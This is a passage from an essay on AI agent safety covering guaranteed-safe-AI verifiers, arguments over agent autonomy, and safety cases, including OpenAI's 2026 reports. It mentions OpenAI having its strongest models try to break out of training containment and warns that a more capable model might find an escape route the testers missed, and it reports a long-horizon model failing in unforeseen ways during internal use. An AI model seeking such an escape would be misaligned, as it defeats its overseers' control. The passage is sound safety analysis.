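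Critics of the programme say the verifier is the easy part and nobody knows how to write the other two components for open-ended work. The review by Dantas and colleagues supports this criticism. Two years after the programme's first statement, the reviewers found no single approach that gave complete and reliable guarantees, handled large tasks, captured what people meant and still let the agent do its job.

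The programme's supporters can reply that the model of the world doesn't have to be complete. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says that how much detail the model needs depends on the specification, and that the model should overestimate possible effects where it can't be exact. For the payment limit, engineers can assume that every dollar the agent sends is lost, so they don't need to model suppliers, invoices or fraud.

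Overestimating an agent's possible effects works well for harms that have to pass through a narrow channel, such as a payment or a command to a valve. It doesn't help much with an agent that gives people advice, because the harm depends on what the words mean to the reader. We would have to assume that any sentence might be harmful, and the agent could say nothing.

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues made a different objection in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025). They argue that the risk to people grows as users hand over more control, so developers should not build agents that work without any human constraints. One reply, which supports limited rather than full autonomy, is that people can't always supervise, as every distant spacecraft shows, and that someone who has to approve hundreds of actions a day may stop reading them. The spacecraft in these cases had a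 limited set of commands, and people chose their goals. An agent with fixed tools and a spending limit isn't fully autonomous in Mitchell and colleagues' sense either, so their position is compatible with most of the methods above.

AI developers have started to adopt the safety case, another practice from older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular context. A safety case can combine proofs, test results and operating rules, so a developer can write one even when no single method would be enough.

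In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documents should be required before a developer continues any reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) run on its most advanced models. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from there to the public.

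Much of OpenAI's argument for safety during training rests on what a model can reach rather than how it is expected to behave. The company says it can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment, so it considers training without live internet access the responsible approach. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the containment. This is a demanding test, but if the next model is more capable than the testers, it may find a way out that they missed.

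One objection is that the developer writes the case for its own product and has a lot of money at stake. OpenAI says that its safety advisory group may review these decisions and that a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. A written case is still more useful than a general assurance, because outsiders who can see it have specific claims to challenge. Reviewers need evidence as well as a good argument, as the review before Mars Polar Lander's descent showed.

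A safety case can also be honest and well argued but still wrong because the tests behind it missed something. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that a model built for long tasks had failed during limited internal use in new ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations based on what it had learned, and added monitoring that covers whole tasks before letting some staff use the model again.
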